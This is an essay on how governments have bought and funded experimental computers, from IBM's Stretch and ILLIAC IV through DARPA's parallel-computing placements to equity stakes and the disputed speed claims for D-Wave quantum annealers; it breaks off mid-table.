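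By April 1959 the machine was more than half built and no longer quite matched its contract. Ballance (1959), in *Stretch Mathematical Planning Group Meeting #15*, records that IBM expected to ask the commission for new terms within 30 days. *Proposed Revision of Contract AT (29-2) 476*, a draft of the terms under discussion, set times for individual operations, such as 1.9 microseconds for a multiplication and 7 for a division. Los Alamos would supply problems typical of its own work, and IBM would run them at its factory in the six months before shipment. The machine would leave the factory once both sides agreed that it was performing adequately, which left a good deal to negotiate. Even so, this was probably a better acceptance test for such a new machine than a multiple of the 704's speed, which depended on the choice of problem.

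Livermore was still waiting for LARC when visitors from IBM came in July 1959. The laboratory expected the machine in mid-November (IBM 1959), but Univac didn't install it until May 1960. The visitors were puzzled that Livermore was also interested in Stretch, and attributed this to competition with Los Alamos. In December 1960, the commission ordered a Stretch for Livermore at $13.5 million, more than three times the price of the first one.

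The second contract was stricter about speed but less ambitious. It allowed 2.48 microseconds for a multiplication and 9 for a division, each about 30% slower than in the earlier draft, with a tolerance of 10%. The overall target was eight times the speed of the IBM 7090, a newer transistor computer. Tests in February and March 1961 suggested that Stretch was only four to five times as fast as a 7090. In April IBM cut the price to $7.78 million, or 58% of the original. The new price was roughly in proportion to the speed customers got, since 58% of eight is about 4.6.

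Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's chief executive, explained the price cut at a press conference in May. He said the company had completely underestimated the cost of building the computer and would take "a good, fat loss". He added that enough orders at the new price could put IBM out of business. The company accepted no orders after May 15.

Estimates of Stretch's speed vary. Worlton said it never ran more than 25 times as fast as a 704, while IBM now says 30 to 40 times and the Computer History Museum says 25 to 50. Much of the difference comes from the choice of program. A clumsily written program might run five or six times faster on Stretch, while one too big for the 704's memory could run a thousand times faster. Independent evidence is scarce, because Adams Associates, a firm that evaluated the machine, ran no speed tests and relied on figures from IBM and Los Alamos.

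| Machine | Measure | Promised | Delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMAD | Result | A large tape-sorting system | Nothing, for about $3.25 million | Snyder |
| HARVEST | Access to fast memory | 0.5 microseconds | 0.9 microseconds | Snyder |
| HARVEST | Time to process one character | 0.2 microseconds | 0.3 microseconds | Snyder |
| HARVEST | Cost | Original estimate | About 32% more | Snyder |
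| HARVEST | Date | About October 1960 | January 1962 | Snyder |
| Stretch | Speed against the 704 | 100 times | At most 25 times | Yasaki |
| Stretch | Speed against the 7090 | 8 times | 4 to 5 times | *Timeline of the IBM Stretch/Harvest Era (1956-1961)* |
| Stretch | Price of the Livermore machine | $13.5 million | $7.78 million | *Timeline of the IBM Stretch/Harvest Era (1956-1961)* |
| Stretch | Date at Los Alamos | May 1960 | April 1961 | *Timeline of the IBM Stretch/Harvest Era (1956-1961)* |
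| LARC | Date at Livermore | November 1959, as of that July | May 1960 | IBM; *Timeline of the IBM Stretch/Harvest Era (1956-1961)* |

### Who paid for Stretch, and who gained

IBM bore the loss, which one report put at $20 million. The loss also hurt Stephen Dunwell, who had run the project. IBM moved him to a research post, where he stayed largely unnoticed until Watson publicly apologized five years later.

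The government did well out of Stretch, and Los Alamos ran its machine for ten years. When users met there in July 1961, Kolsky reported that the laboratory's staff were "almost uniformly happy about the machine". Ed Voorhees of Los Alamos later called it one of the best bargains the government ever got. Britain's Atomic Weapons Research Establishment received a Stretch in February 1962, and France's atomic energy commission received one in November 1963.

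IBM recovered much of what it had lost on Stretch by using the technology in other machines. Its engineers put Stretch's new transistors and memory in the 7090, which they finished in June 1960, before any Stretch had left the factory. computer-history.info's *The IBM 7030 (STRETCH)* explains that the 7090 was less ambitious and could run programs that customers already had for the older 709. The 7090 sold very well. Several Stretch designers then worked on System/360, IBM's main product line from 1964. The day after IBM announced System/360, Dunwell wrote to Watson that it was "in many respects the image of Stretch".

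Dunwell had an obvious interest in saying so, but the list of shared features is long, from the eight-bit byte to the protection of one program's memory from another. What IBM would have done without the project is less clear. Philco and Control Data were also building transistor computers by 1960, so IBM would surely have had to follow, but Stretch probably got it there sooner. The by-products are easier to assess than those of SAGE, because the company that took the loss also earned the later profits. IBM had thought about this in advance. At the meeting in April 1959, one of its patent attorneys discussed with a Los Alamos scientist what he could safely say about Stretch at a conference in Paris.

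### ILLIAC IV

ILLIAC IV departed further from existing practice than Stretch had. Daniel Slotnick of the University of Illinois wanted 256 processors to carry out the same instruction simultaneously, each on its own data. This design would suit problems such as the flow of air over a wing, where a program repeats one calculation at many points. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, agreed in 1966 to pay for it, and Burroughs became the main contractor. The goal was a billion operations a second. Histories usually give the original cost estimate as about $8 million.

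The design relied on circuits that Texas Instruments could not make in time. Burroughs used simpler ones, which took up more space and left no room for the planned memory, so the project switched to semiconductor memory chips, then almost untried in large computers. ARPA kept paying as the estimates rose, but it reduced the machine to 64 processors, a quarter of the plan. The smaller machine cost about $31 million. The cost per processor rose from roughly $31,000 to $484,000, although this exaggerates the overrun, since a machine of either size would have needed most of the design work.

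By then ILLIAC IV had also lost its site in Illinois. Students there protested in 1970 against the Pentagon's plans to use the computer, and ARPA came to doubt that the campus was safe for it. NASA's Ames Research Center in California, which studied airflow, took the machine in 1972. It did not work properly when it arrived. Engineers got the first programs to run in 1973, but the answers were unreliable. In 1975 they spent about four months replacing some 110,000 resistors, rewiring parts of the machine and slowing it down further. Regular service began only when this work was done, more than three years after delivery. A few months later, Los Alamos began its trial of the first Cray-1, a more conventional supercomputer.

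ARPA's decision to stop at 64 processors limited the damage, and the machine did useful work on airflow until 1981. It also gave engineers early experience with semiconductor memory and with programming many processors at once. These results may have been enough for ARPA, which wanted to know whether the idea would work, but NSA would have needed more because it had 37 tons of intercepted material arriving every month.

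### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs compared

Fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts affect a project from the first bid. IBM offered Stretch at a fixed price far below what the machine would cost, although a fixed price ought to make a vendor cautious. It did so partly because its estimates were bad and partly because it expected to gain in other ways. In a planning paper, IBM described Stretch as a way to secure the leading scientific customers for the early 1960s. A vendor that expects such benefits may bid below cost even if its engineers are honest about the difficulties. Under cost reimbursement, a low estimate costs the vendor almost nothing, so the buyer has to judge the estimate for itself.

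A vendor on a fixed price has good reason to refuse changes during the design work. When Los Alamos asked for new instructions in 1959, IBM's engineers replied that the design was "well beyond the stage where new instruction sequences can be added". They agreed to study a few of the requests and turned down most of the others. NOMAD's design, by contrast, kept changing after the award, and the government paid for each change. Refusing changes helps a project finish if the buyer knows what it needs. In 1955 NSA was still working out what it needed, so holding IBM to a design meant for physicists would have been a mistake.

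When engineering problems arise under a fixed-price contract, the vendor pays for the search for a solution and has a strong incentive to end it quickly, if necessary by delivering a slower machine. The buyer then depends on its acceptance test. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the vendor can keep looking at the buyer's expense, which is sometimes what the buyer wants, as with a tape system that takes years to perfect. But the monthly bills look much the same whether the engineers are close to a solution or stuck. It took a separate evaluation to stop NOMAD, and when ILLIAC IV's costs rose, ARPA bought fewer processors rather than cancelling the project.

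A fixed price can also keep a project from being canceled. If the Atomic Energy Commission had been reimbursing IBM's costs, it would have borne much of the $20 million loss, when it had expected to pay $4.2 million. It might well have canceled a computer that went on to serve it for a decade. IBM could not easily abandon the project, because it had made promises to its customers and needed the technology.

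The consequences for the commission's laboratories came later, when they wanted a successor to Stretch. An IBM survey in August 1958 had found about 30 possible customers for Stretch at a rent of $200,000 a month, and more than 100 at half that rent. But IBM was losing money on each machine at the reduced price, so it dropped both Stretch and its plans for a "Super Stretch." In 1963 Kolsky was urging the company to start a similar project to win back its large scientific customers, but IBM's next machine of that class didn't ship until 1967. The laboratories could turn to Control Data, which took the lead with its 6600 in 1964. An agency with only one capable vendor would have been in a much worse position.

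NSA also tried committing to less at a time. In 1955 it hired Philco to build SOLO, one of the first transistor computers, with the idea of ordering 40. The first cost just over $1 million after several overruns and needed about a year of repairs. NSA used it for research and bought no more. From 1958 to 1963 the agency also ran a research program called LIGHTNING, which paid several companies to develop circuits a thousand times faster without asking any of them for a finished computer. Most of the new devices had little success, including a superconducting switch that IBM worked on. But it was much harder for a program that promised no machine to fail, and Hogan counts LIGHTNING as a success because it produced better instruments and a better understanding of very fast signals.

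Buying in stages helps most if the buyer waits for the result of one stage before paying for the next. NSA did this with SOLO but not entirely with HARVEST. It paid for work on HARVEST's fast memory because its engineers thought the memory was one of the weakest parts of the design, but then ordered the whole computer two years before IBM abandoned that memory.

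## When the buyer also finances the vendor

In the 1980s DARPA went further than it had with ILLIAC IV. It paid young companies to develop parallel computers, helped government laboratories buy them, and reported on how well the effort was going. An agency in this position finds it hard to judge the product, because a poor test result reflects badly on its own investment and each machine it helps to install looks like evidence that a customer is satisfied.

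The reasons for spending the money are also easy to confuse, and success means something different for each. An agency may need a machine for a job it has to do now, or it may want to keep a company in business as a future supplier. It may also want to advance a whole field, whoever ends up selling the products.

| Aim | Good evidence of success | Weak evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Meet a need | Users do their work better than with the baseline, and keep paying from their own budgets | Many installed machines |
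| Keep a supplier alive | The company still sells what the agency needs after the support ends | A new contract or a higher share price |
| Advance a field | Other people, including rivals, build on the results sooner than they otherwise would have | The technology becomes common years later |

### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The program lasted ten years and cost about a billion dollars, according to *Computer technology*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. The program paid for new chips and computer designs, software to assist Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

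The applications were partly a way to sell the program. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought it foolish to promise particular uses for such uncertain technology. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, understood the uncertainty but also knew what it took to get a larger budget. According to an account quoted in Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he reasoned that the phrase "technology base" meant little to people outside computing. DARPA therefore presented the program as a way to meet three military needs, though its purpose was largely to advance computing.

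The program met those needs poorly. The Army's vehicle eventually followed roads at low speed, but the Army did not adopt it. The Navy did use some of the planning software at its Pacific Fleet headquarters. Nothing in the program came close to the machine intelligence the plan had described. The program did better with parallel computing. When DARPA began, few manufacturers sold parallel machines, and most scientists ignored them. GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993), otherwise a critical review, credits the agency with largely proving the approach feasible.

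Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the program, that even its veterans disagreed about its goals and achievements. DARPA commissioned the history. According to the preface, the agency wanted the contract to require an "acceptable" manuscript, while the historians' university insisted on their best effort to understand the program. A later contract required DARPA's approval before publication. A new office director then concluded that the agency could not benefit from the history, because a favorable one would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would exploit a critical one. DARPA withdrew its support. The historians found more and better documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements than they got from the agency, although they saw little sign of a cover-up.

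### How DARPA placed its machines

A massively parallel computer divides a problem among hundreds or thousands of processors. Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company that Danny Hillis of MIT helped found in the early 1980s, built one of the most radical designs. Its first Connection Machine had up to 65,536 very simple processors, which all carried out the same instruction at once. Hillis intended it for artificial intelligence, but the market for AI computers barely existed, and the company soon turned to scientific computing.

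DARPA had no laboratories of its own, so it placed the computers at other organizations' sites. Its development contracts gave the government options to buy early copies at a discount. By early 1993 it had helped place 24 computers from Thinking Machines and 44 from Intel, but none from their main rivals, Kendall Square Research, nCUBE and MasPar, which had no such contracts. Some researchers and vendors complained of favoritism, and the House Armed Services Committee asked GAO to review the program. *GAO Criticizes ARPA on Architecture Research* (Osuna and Weingarten, 1993) reported that GAO cleared the agency of serious misconduct but upheld the complaint about narrow buying.

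DARPA had good reasons to bypass normal purchasing. A government laboratory could take two or three years to buy a large computer, and by then vendors would have brought out a new generation. Early users could also find faults while the designers still had time to fix them, but researchers and industry representatives told GAO that two or three machines at important sites were enough for that. Intel's first two deliveries were prototypes. The later ones were commercial products, and several went to places such as a Navy center exploring uses in antisubmarine warfare. If these later machines were meant to show what parallel computers were good for, DARPA had no reason to exclude machines it had not financed.

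This criticism seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it has a practical side.

A laboratory that could get an Intel machine quickly and at a discount had less reason to try one from nCUBE. More scientists then learned to program Intel machines, which made the next one easier to justify. The number of installed machines therefore partly reflected DARPA's help.

It also reflected some real demand. GAO's lists show that DARPA paid for 17 of the 32 new computers in Intel's Touchstone series, and other agencies paid for the other 15. The Navy and NASA supplied about $9.5 million of the $10.6 million spent on three CM-5s, the newest Connection Machines. These buyers presumably expected the machines to be useful, but the discounts and faster purchasing make it hard to know whether they would have chosen the same ones in an open competition.

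Buyers had little performance data. DARPA did not require its researchers to report results in a standard form or by a set date, and it had stopped issuing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988. A NASA official had heard opinions of the CM-5 ranging from "terrific" to "atrocious" but had seen no numbers to support either. DARPA opposed a single set of benchmark tests on the reasonable technical ground that the designs differed too much. It suggested instead that users try software modules written for their own fields. That could help an individual buyer, but nobody was collecting the results so that others could compare machines.

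DARPA officials generally agreed that they could manage the program better but disputed some of GAO's findings. In January 1992 they had invited other vendors to qualify for placements, but had placed none of those vendors' machines when GAO finished its work. They had also paid for improvements to two Kendall Square computers, which GAO did not consider comparable to placing new ones. On software, they replied that they already funded most of the prominent researchers. GAO answered that scientists still lacked stable, reliable systems and that only the most skilled programmers could make good use of the machines.

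A year later, representatives of the wider federal program sent Congress a list of its successes (HPCC Program, 1994). The first was that more than a dozen research centers were running over 100 parallel machines. That count is weak evidence of how much useful work the machines did.

### The end of Thinking Machines

In June 1993, Thinking Machines' CM-5s took the top four places on the first TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by speed on a standard problem. Fourteen months later, the company filed for bankruptcy protection. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995), a magazine article, reports that the company had three chief executives in two years and was losing money much faster than it had ever made it. The article's headline attributes the failure to a company that "never grasped the basics", whereas the usual explanation was that science funding had fallen after the Cold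 War.

DARPA's support evidently did not save Thinking Machines, but it is hard to argue that the support ruined the company, because other supercomputer vendors were failing too. *NSA and the Supercomputer Industry*, a declassified article, counts sixteen American vendors that had failed or left the field within a few years. It attributes these losses to lower government investment, the shift to parallel designs and heavier research spending by Japanese companies, among other causes. Kendall Square, which DARPA had not favored, also stopped making computers in 1994.

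Gilliam, who compares DARPA's investments in ILLIAC IV and Thinking Machines, notes that some people see both as successes and others as "abject failures". Defenders point out that nearly every supercomputer is now massively parallel. In late 1996 an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories became the first to exceed a trillion operations a second on the TOP500 benchmark. It drew on Intel's DARPA-funded work and reached that speed about when DARPA had hoped, although DARPA's goal was to reach it on real scientific problems.

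The defense is strongest for Intel's approach, which connected ordinary microprocessors that could each run their own instructions. Thinking Machines itself had moved to such processors with the CM-5, though its original idea of applying one instruction to many pieces of data at once survives in modern graphics processors. But nCUBE and MasPar were selling parallel computers without DARPA development contracts, and microprocessors were getting cheaper every year, so parallel computing would very likely have become standard anyway. DARPA probably made this happen sooner, perhaps by several years, and trained many of the people who knew how to use parallel computers.

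That achievement advanced the field, but it does not mean the laboratories got good value from the machines they installed around 1990. According to GAO, by 1993 parallel computers had outperformed conventional supercomputers on only a few applications.

### NSA and Cray Computer

Cray Computer Corporation was the second company founded by Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers. In May 1993 it delivered its first Cray-3 to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). NCAR's *Cray Computer Corporation* notes that the machine had the fastest clock of any supercomputer then available. But Livermore had canceled its order for a Cray-3 in 1991, and the company was short of cash.

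In August 1994, the month Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy, NSA agreed to develop a new version of the Cray-3 with Cray. *Cray/NSA Info* (1994), an anonymous posting to a mailing list, reproduces the announcement of the contract, which was worth up to $9.2 million. Up to $4.2 million would cover Cray's development costs, according to Tech Monitor, and the government would provide about $400,000 in software consulting. The design connected a Cray-3 to many chips that put simple processors next to the memory. The Supercomputing Research Center, which worked for NSA, had developed the chips, and a feasibility study had recommended the combination in September 1993.

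The company closed the following March (Smith, 1995, *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*). The details of the contract suggest that NSA mainly wanted the machine, rather than to rescue the company. The agency had studied the design a year earlier and was supplying its own chips, and $4.2 million was far too little to support a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips depended less on Cray's survival than the machine did, because the government's own researchers had designed them.

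NSA still took a risk that a technical study could not remove, because even if the design worked perfectly, the agency would need somebody to finish, repair and improve it. A buyer that finances a weak vendor has to examine the company's accounts as carefully as its technology.

### In-Q-Tel

In 1999, the CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor funded mostly by the government, to reach companies that did not normally work for intelligence agencies. Agencies describe their problems, and In-Q-Tel looks for young companies whose products might help. It usually invests a modest amount alongside private investors and often pays the company to adapt its product for government users. An agency can then try the product and decide whether to buy it.

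This arrangement separates the investment from the purchase, at least on paper. *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) describes an agreement between the Pentagon, the CIA and In-Q-Tel that divides the work similarly. In-Q-Tel will search for and examine technology in six areas, including AI and quantum technology. The Pentagon has to find offices willing to adopt what In-Q-Tel recommends, and hopes to get prototypes into battlefield evaluations within 12 months.

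An investment from In-Q-Tel shows that informed people looked at a company and thought an agency might want its product, but not that the product works or that any agency uses it. In-Q-Tel invested in the quantum computing company D-Wave, for example, but investors in young companies expect some of them to fail.

An investment should reassure a buyer less if the investor often backs products that do not work. The system in the earlier invented example had a 30% chance of working. Suppose the investor backs 20% of products that will work and 5% of those that will not. If it backs this system, the chance that the system will work is (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05), or about 63%. If the investor instead backs 15% of products that will not work, the chance is about 36%.

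Even with a 63% chance, the agency should hold a trial before buying, as the earlier example showed for 60%. In-Q-Tel's true rates are not public and cannot be estimated from its best-known successes. A useful record would list every investment and show which products agencies tested, which they bought with their own money and which they were still using several years later.

### When the government becomes a shareholder

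In 2025 and 2026 the US government also took shares in computing companies directly. The largest deal was with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) described it as part of an attempt to revive a "beleaguered company" and increase domestic chip production. About $5.7 billion of the money came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, an existing program to make chips for defense.

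According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the government would receive up to 433.3 million shares at a little over $20 each, below the market price. The government must vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions to protect its own interests. It can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 only if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51% within five years. That clause gives Intel a reason to keep a business that the government wants in American hands.

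The shares tied to Secure Enclave stay in escrow until the government pays for the work. If some of the money remains unpaid when the program ends, whatever the reason, the government gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. If the government paid none of the $3.2 billion, it would still receive about 79 million shares. The government is Intel's customer, funder and one of its largest shareholders, so a decision about whether Intel has met the program's conditions also affects the value of the government's shares. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could find the deal unauthorized.

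Quantum computing came next. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent worth $2.013 billion with nine companies and said it would take a minority stake in each. Its reasons included national security, jobs, unsolved engineering problems and a return for taxpayers. By September it had signed final awards worth up to $775 million with five of them (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). A sixth award, of up to $100 million, went to Atom Computing in November (NIST, 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*).

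Three of the companies, D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum, each handed over shares worth their full $100 million award when they signed. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) reports from their filings that about half of the cash depends on later milestones. Holding back cash gives the companies a reason to deliver and limits what the government spends if they do not. How well this works depends on who decides that a company has met a milestone, because the department that makes the payment also owns shares that may rise on news of the milestone.

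None of these awards is an order for a machine. According to the Department of Commerce, D-Wave's award, for instance, is meant to fund better manufacturing processes, more qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and lower error rates. If D-Wave meets those targets and publishes how it did so, other companies may benefit too. If its share price doubles, taxpayers will have made a good investment. A defense agency with a scheduling problem would still have to find out whether D-Wave's machine solves it better than an ordinary computer.

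## How vendor performance claims are made and checked

D-Wave, a Canadian company with In-Q-Tel among its investors, sold a quantum annealer in 2011 to Lockheed Martin, the defense contractor, which installed it at the University of Southern California. Google, NASA and the Universities Space Research Association together bought a newer model in 2013. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the machines are faster than ordinary computers. Published answers range from more than 100 million times faster to 100 times slower. Most of the measurements seem to be sound, but the researchers chose different problems, compared the machines with different conventional methods, and disagreed about what time to count and how to treat failed runs.

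### What a quantum annealer does

A D-Wave machine works on one type of problem. Each variable is either +1 or −1, and the programmer sets penalties for particular values and for particular pairs of values. The machine searches for the combination with the lowest total penalty. If three variables all carry a penalty for matching one another, no combination avoids every penalty, because at least two of the three must match. The number of possible combinations grows from eight with three variables to more than 10^132 with 439. Programmers can translate many scheduling and planning problems into this form.

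Simulated annealing, a common conventional method, starts from a random combination and changes one variable at a time. Early in the run, it accepts some changes that worsen the result so that it can climb out of a poor solution to a better one. A quantum annealer represents the variables with superconducting qubits and can, in principle, tunnel through the barrier between two solutions instead of climbing over it. Tunneling should help most when the barriers are tall and narrow. Neither method is certain to find the best answer in a single run.

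### Time to solution

Because a run can fail, researchers repeat it. If one run has a chance p of finding the best answer, the chance that R runs all fail is (1 − p)^R. For 99% confidence, that chance has to fall to 1%, which takes

R = ln(1 − 0.99) / ln(1 − p)

runs. The time to solution is R multiplied by the length of one run. With p = 0.01 and runs of 20 microseconds, the machine needs 459 runs, or about 9.2 milliseconds. A hundred runs might seem enough for a 1% chance, but they would find the answer only 63% of the time.

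| Chance that one run succeeds | Runs for 99% confidence | Time at 20 microseconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| 1% | 459 | 9.2 milliseconds |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 0.92 seconds |

The formula doesn't work if the machine never finds the answer, because the tester then has no estimate of p. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, had this problem with a D-Wave Two. With the penalties encoded in only one way, the machine never solved some problems in 10,000 runs, while simulated annealing solved them all. Dropping the unsolved problems would make the machine look faster. Rønnow and colleagues reported percentiles instead. The 99th percentile is the time needed to solve all but the hardest 1% of problems, and it suits a buyer who can't tell in advance which problems will be hard.

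The tester also has to decide when to start the clock. *Quantum annealing with more than one hundred qubits* (2013), a study of Lockheed's first machine, describes programming the machine, letting it cool for 2.5 seconds and then making 1,000 runs of five microseconds each. The runs took five milliseconds in all, or 0.2% of the time spent cooling and running. A physicist studying the annealing process would reasonably count only the five milliseconds, but an analyst waiting for an answer has to wait for the cooling too.

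Predictions about larger problems can be wrong for a less obvious reason. The D-Wave Two could not make a run shorter than 20 microseconds, which was longer than small problems needed. Because it wasted time on small problems, its total time at first grew slowly as the problems got bigger. Extrapolating from this slow growth would predict a lead on large problems that might never appear. Rønnow and colleagues produced the same illusion with two conventional programs. When they forced one to make overly long runs, it seemed to be gaining on the other but was really falling behind.

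### How a lead of 3,600 times disappeared

In 2013 Catherine McGeoch of Amherst College and Cong Wang of Simon Fraser University compared a D-Wave Two with three conventional programs on three kinds of hard problem. The most widely quoted result came from 600 random problems that matched the chip's layout, with up to 439 variables, one for each working qubit. *A note on QUBO instances defined on Chimera graphs* (Dash, 2013) reports that D-Wave ran for 491 milliseconds and found the best answer to 585 of them. CPLEX, IBM's commercial optimization program, took up to half an hour. In a July 2013 talk, the physicist Matthias Troyer, a co-author of the 2014 study, showed a slide with the claim that D-Wave was "3600x faster than classical computers", followed by an exclamation mark and a question mark (Troyer, 2013).

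Dash worked for IBM, so he had an interest in defending CPLEX. He obtained the problems from D-Wave and the two researchers and ran them again on the same version of CPLEX, but he wrote them differently. The original version multiplied pairs of variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Dash replaced each product with a new variable that could not be larger than either original and had to be at least their sum minus one. These conditions made the new variable equal the product, so the problem stayed the same, but CPLEX could now use its better-developed methods for linear problems. The hardest problem took 94 seconds on a single core of a laptop.

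CPLEX also did more work than D-Wave, because it proved that no better answer existed, which D-Wave did not do. When Dash gave CPLEX the best answer at the start, it still needed 23 seconds on average for the largest problems, only slightly less than before, so almost all of its time went into the proof. A fairer comparison would use a program that, like D-Wave, only looks for good answers.

| Conventional method | Time on the largest problems | Compared with D-Wave's 0.491 seconds |
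|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, original version | Up to about 1,800 seconds | About 3,600 times slower |
| CPLEX, linear version | At most 94 seconds | About 190 times slower |
| Simple random search on eight cores | 0.25 seconds | About twice as fast |
| A specialized search by Alex Selby, on one core | About 0.01 seconds | About 50 times as fast |

Selby ran his program on similar but not identical problems, and D-Wave had usually found its best answer after about a quarter of a second. Even so, better conventional methods eliminated D-Wave's lead within months, though its result had not changed.

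The choice of problem mattered almost as much. When Dash removed the penalties on single variables, CPLEX's worst time rose from 94 seconds on one core to more than 20,000 seconds on eight. McGeoch and Wang's paper had also described the problems incorrectly. Dash found that CPLEX could solve problems matching the paper's description in less than 0.2 seconds on average, even with 512 variables. An agency checking a claim like this should therefore ask for the problem files as well as the report. D-Wave deserves some credit for supplying its files.

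### Are random problems a fair test?

Rønnow and colleagues tested the D-Wave Two at the University of Southern California on random problems with up to 503 variables. Their main baseline was a carefully optimized simulated annealing program. The D-Wave Two uses more qubits on larger problems, while an ordinary processor stays the same size. To avoid mistaking the extra hardware for a quantum effect, they compared the machine with a hypothetical conventional chip that would grow in the same way.

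"Defining and Detecting Quantum Speedup" found no evidence of a quantum speedup across its whole set of test problems. On individual problems, D-Wave's annealer was sometimes up to ten times faster than conventional software when only the annealing runs were timed, but in many cases it was at least 100 times slower. Its advantage tended to disappear when the total time was counted. The paper attributed the difference from McGeoch and Wang's result to the baseline, since their earlier test had compared the annealer with general-purpose software on a single core.

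Supporters of the machine reasonably objected that random problems of this kind have only low barriers, so tunneling has little to offer. Rønnow and colleagues accepted that other problems might matter more in practice. Hen, Job and colleagues (2015), in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, tried problems built around a known answer, which let them adjust the difficulty. They found no speedup on the hardest problems but could not rule one out on some of the easier ones. At Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, Wendt, Shulenburger and colleagues found that D-Wave's machines scaled "roughly on par with classical approaches" on some hard problems.

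Researchers at D-Wave also questioned whether finding the best answer was the right goal. They proposed measuring how long each method takes to reach an answer of a given quality. This is sensible for a scheduling office, which would probably accept a plan within 1% of the best one. The comparison still needs a strong baseline, because programs like Selby's also find good answers quickly.

The buyers made this debate possible by giving researchers access to the machines and letting them publish disappointing results, which a codebreaking agency could hardly have done. Some of the researchers behind the 2014 study worked for Google, which had just helped to buy a D-Wave Two.

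### A hundred million times faster

The largest figure also came from Google. *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* (Denchev, Boixo and colleagues, 2015) used problems built from pairs of eight-qubit clusters. In each pair, a strong field pulls one cluster toward the right answer, while a weak field at first pulls the other toward the wrong one. All eight variables in the second cluster must flip to correct the mistake. Simulated annealing flips them one at a time and must pass through several worse combinations, but the quantum annealer can tunnel straight to the better one.

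On problems with 945 variables, a D-Wave 2X was about 180 million times faster than simulated annealing on one processor core. Simulated annealing needed about a billion runs to solve a typical problem of this size. Those runs are independent, so dividing them among a million cores could reduce the D-Wave's advantage to roughly 180 times. A million cores are expensive, but the example shows how much the claimed speedup depends on comparing the machine with a single core.

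Denchev and colleagues wrote that they had "specifically engineered" the problem to make simulated annealing fail, and that nobody could claim a quantum speedup from their result. Selby's method and others like it could solve most problems that fit the chip much faster than the annealer. Selby's program avoids the barrier by treating whole groups of qubits as single variables.

Denchev and colleagues expected such programs to stop working on future annealers, which would have more connections between qubits. They also warned against judging a new chip by an old one. From tests on an earlier model, they had predicted a lead of 10,000 times at 1,000 variables, but the lead on a quieter, colder chip was more than 10,000 times larger than that. A poor result for one machine is therefore weak evidence about its successor. But a buyer has to judge the machine on offer, and a good result on a problem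 designed to suit that machine is weak evidence of its usefulness. Denchev and colleagues wrote that a suitable problem must have a valuable solution, fit on the hardware and run faster there, and their own crafted problem had no practical value.

### Simulating magnets

D-Wave's strongest claim concerns physics rather than optimization. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) used two D-Wave processors to simulate a magnetic material under rapidly changing fields. *Science* published the work in 2025 under a more modest title, *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation*. Most of the team worked for D-Wave, including McGeoch, who had since joined the company.

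If no conventional computer can calculate the right answer, nobody can directly check a quantum computer's answer. King and colleagues therefore began with systems small enough to calculate accurately on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the annealer's results agreed closely with those calculations. For larger systems, they checked that the results followed the known laws for this kind of transition, and they estimated how much work a conventional computer would need by extrapolating from the small systems.

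King and colleagues compared the annealer with three leading families of conventional methods. For the fastest changes, which took two nanoseconds, one of these methods easily beat it. For changes lasting 20 nanoseconds, two of the three had trouble even on an eight-by-eight grid. The third matched the annealer on that grid, but the computing resources it needed grew exponentially with the grid's width. The researchers concluded that no known method could match the annealer on the larger systems in a reasonable time.

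The first replies came in March 2025, the same month as the *Science* article. *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025) reports simulations of up to 128 spins, the tiny magnets in the model, on a three-dimensional diamond lattice. The method described the quantum state with a formula based on the physics and adjusted its parameters as the simulation advanced. Errors stayed below 7%, no larger than those of existing quantum hardware. Another group reported good results with improved versions of methods that King and colleagues had tested.

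King and his co-authors answered that group in April. They agreed that the new methods were a real advance, but pointed out that the group had not attempted the most complex layout, the largest three-dimensional systems or the longest run times. In their view, the replies had narrowed the range of problems on which the annealer was ahead but had not overturned the claim. That seems fair, and the exchange also shows why a comparison with every "known" method should include a date.

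### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA began checking the claims of quantum computing companies more systematically in July 2024, through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. The agency is trying to find out whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033. It defines this as a machine whose computational value exceeds its cost.

The definition excludes success on problems of no value, but somebody has to estimate the value, and the estimate depends on the baseline. A quantum computer that costs $500 million over its lifetime and produces chemistry results worth $600 million seems to qualify, but no sensible buyer would choose it if a conventional computer could produce the same results for $50 million.

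DARPA checks each company in three stages and raises the possible award at each one:

| Stage | What DARPA examines | Maximum award | Companies listed on October 8, 2026 |
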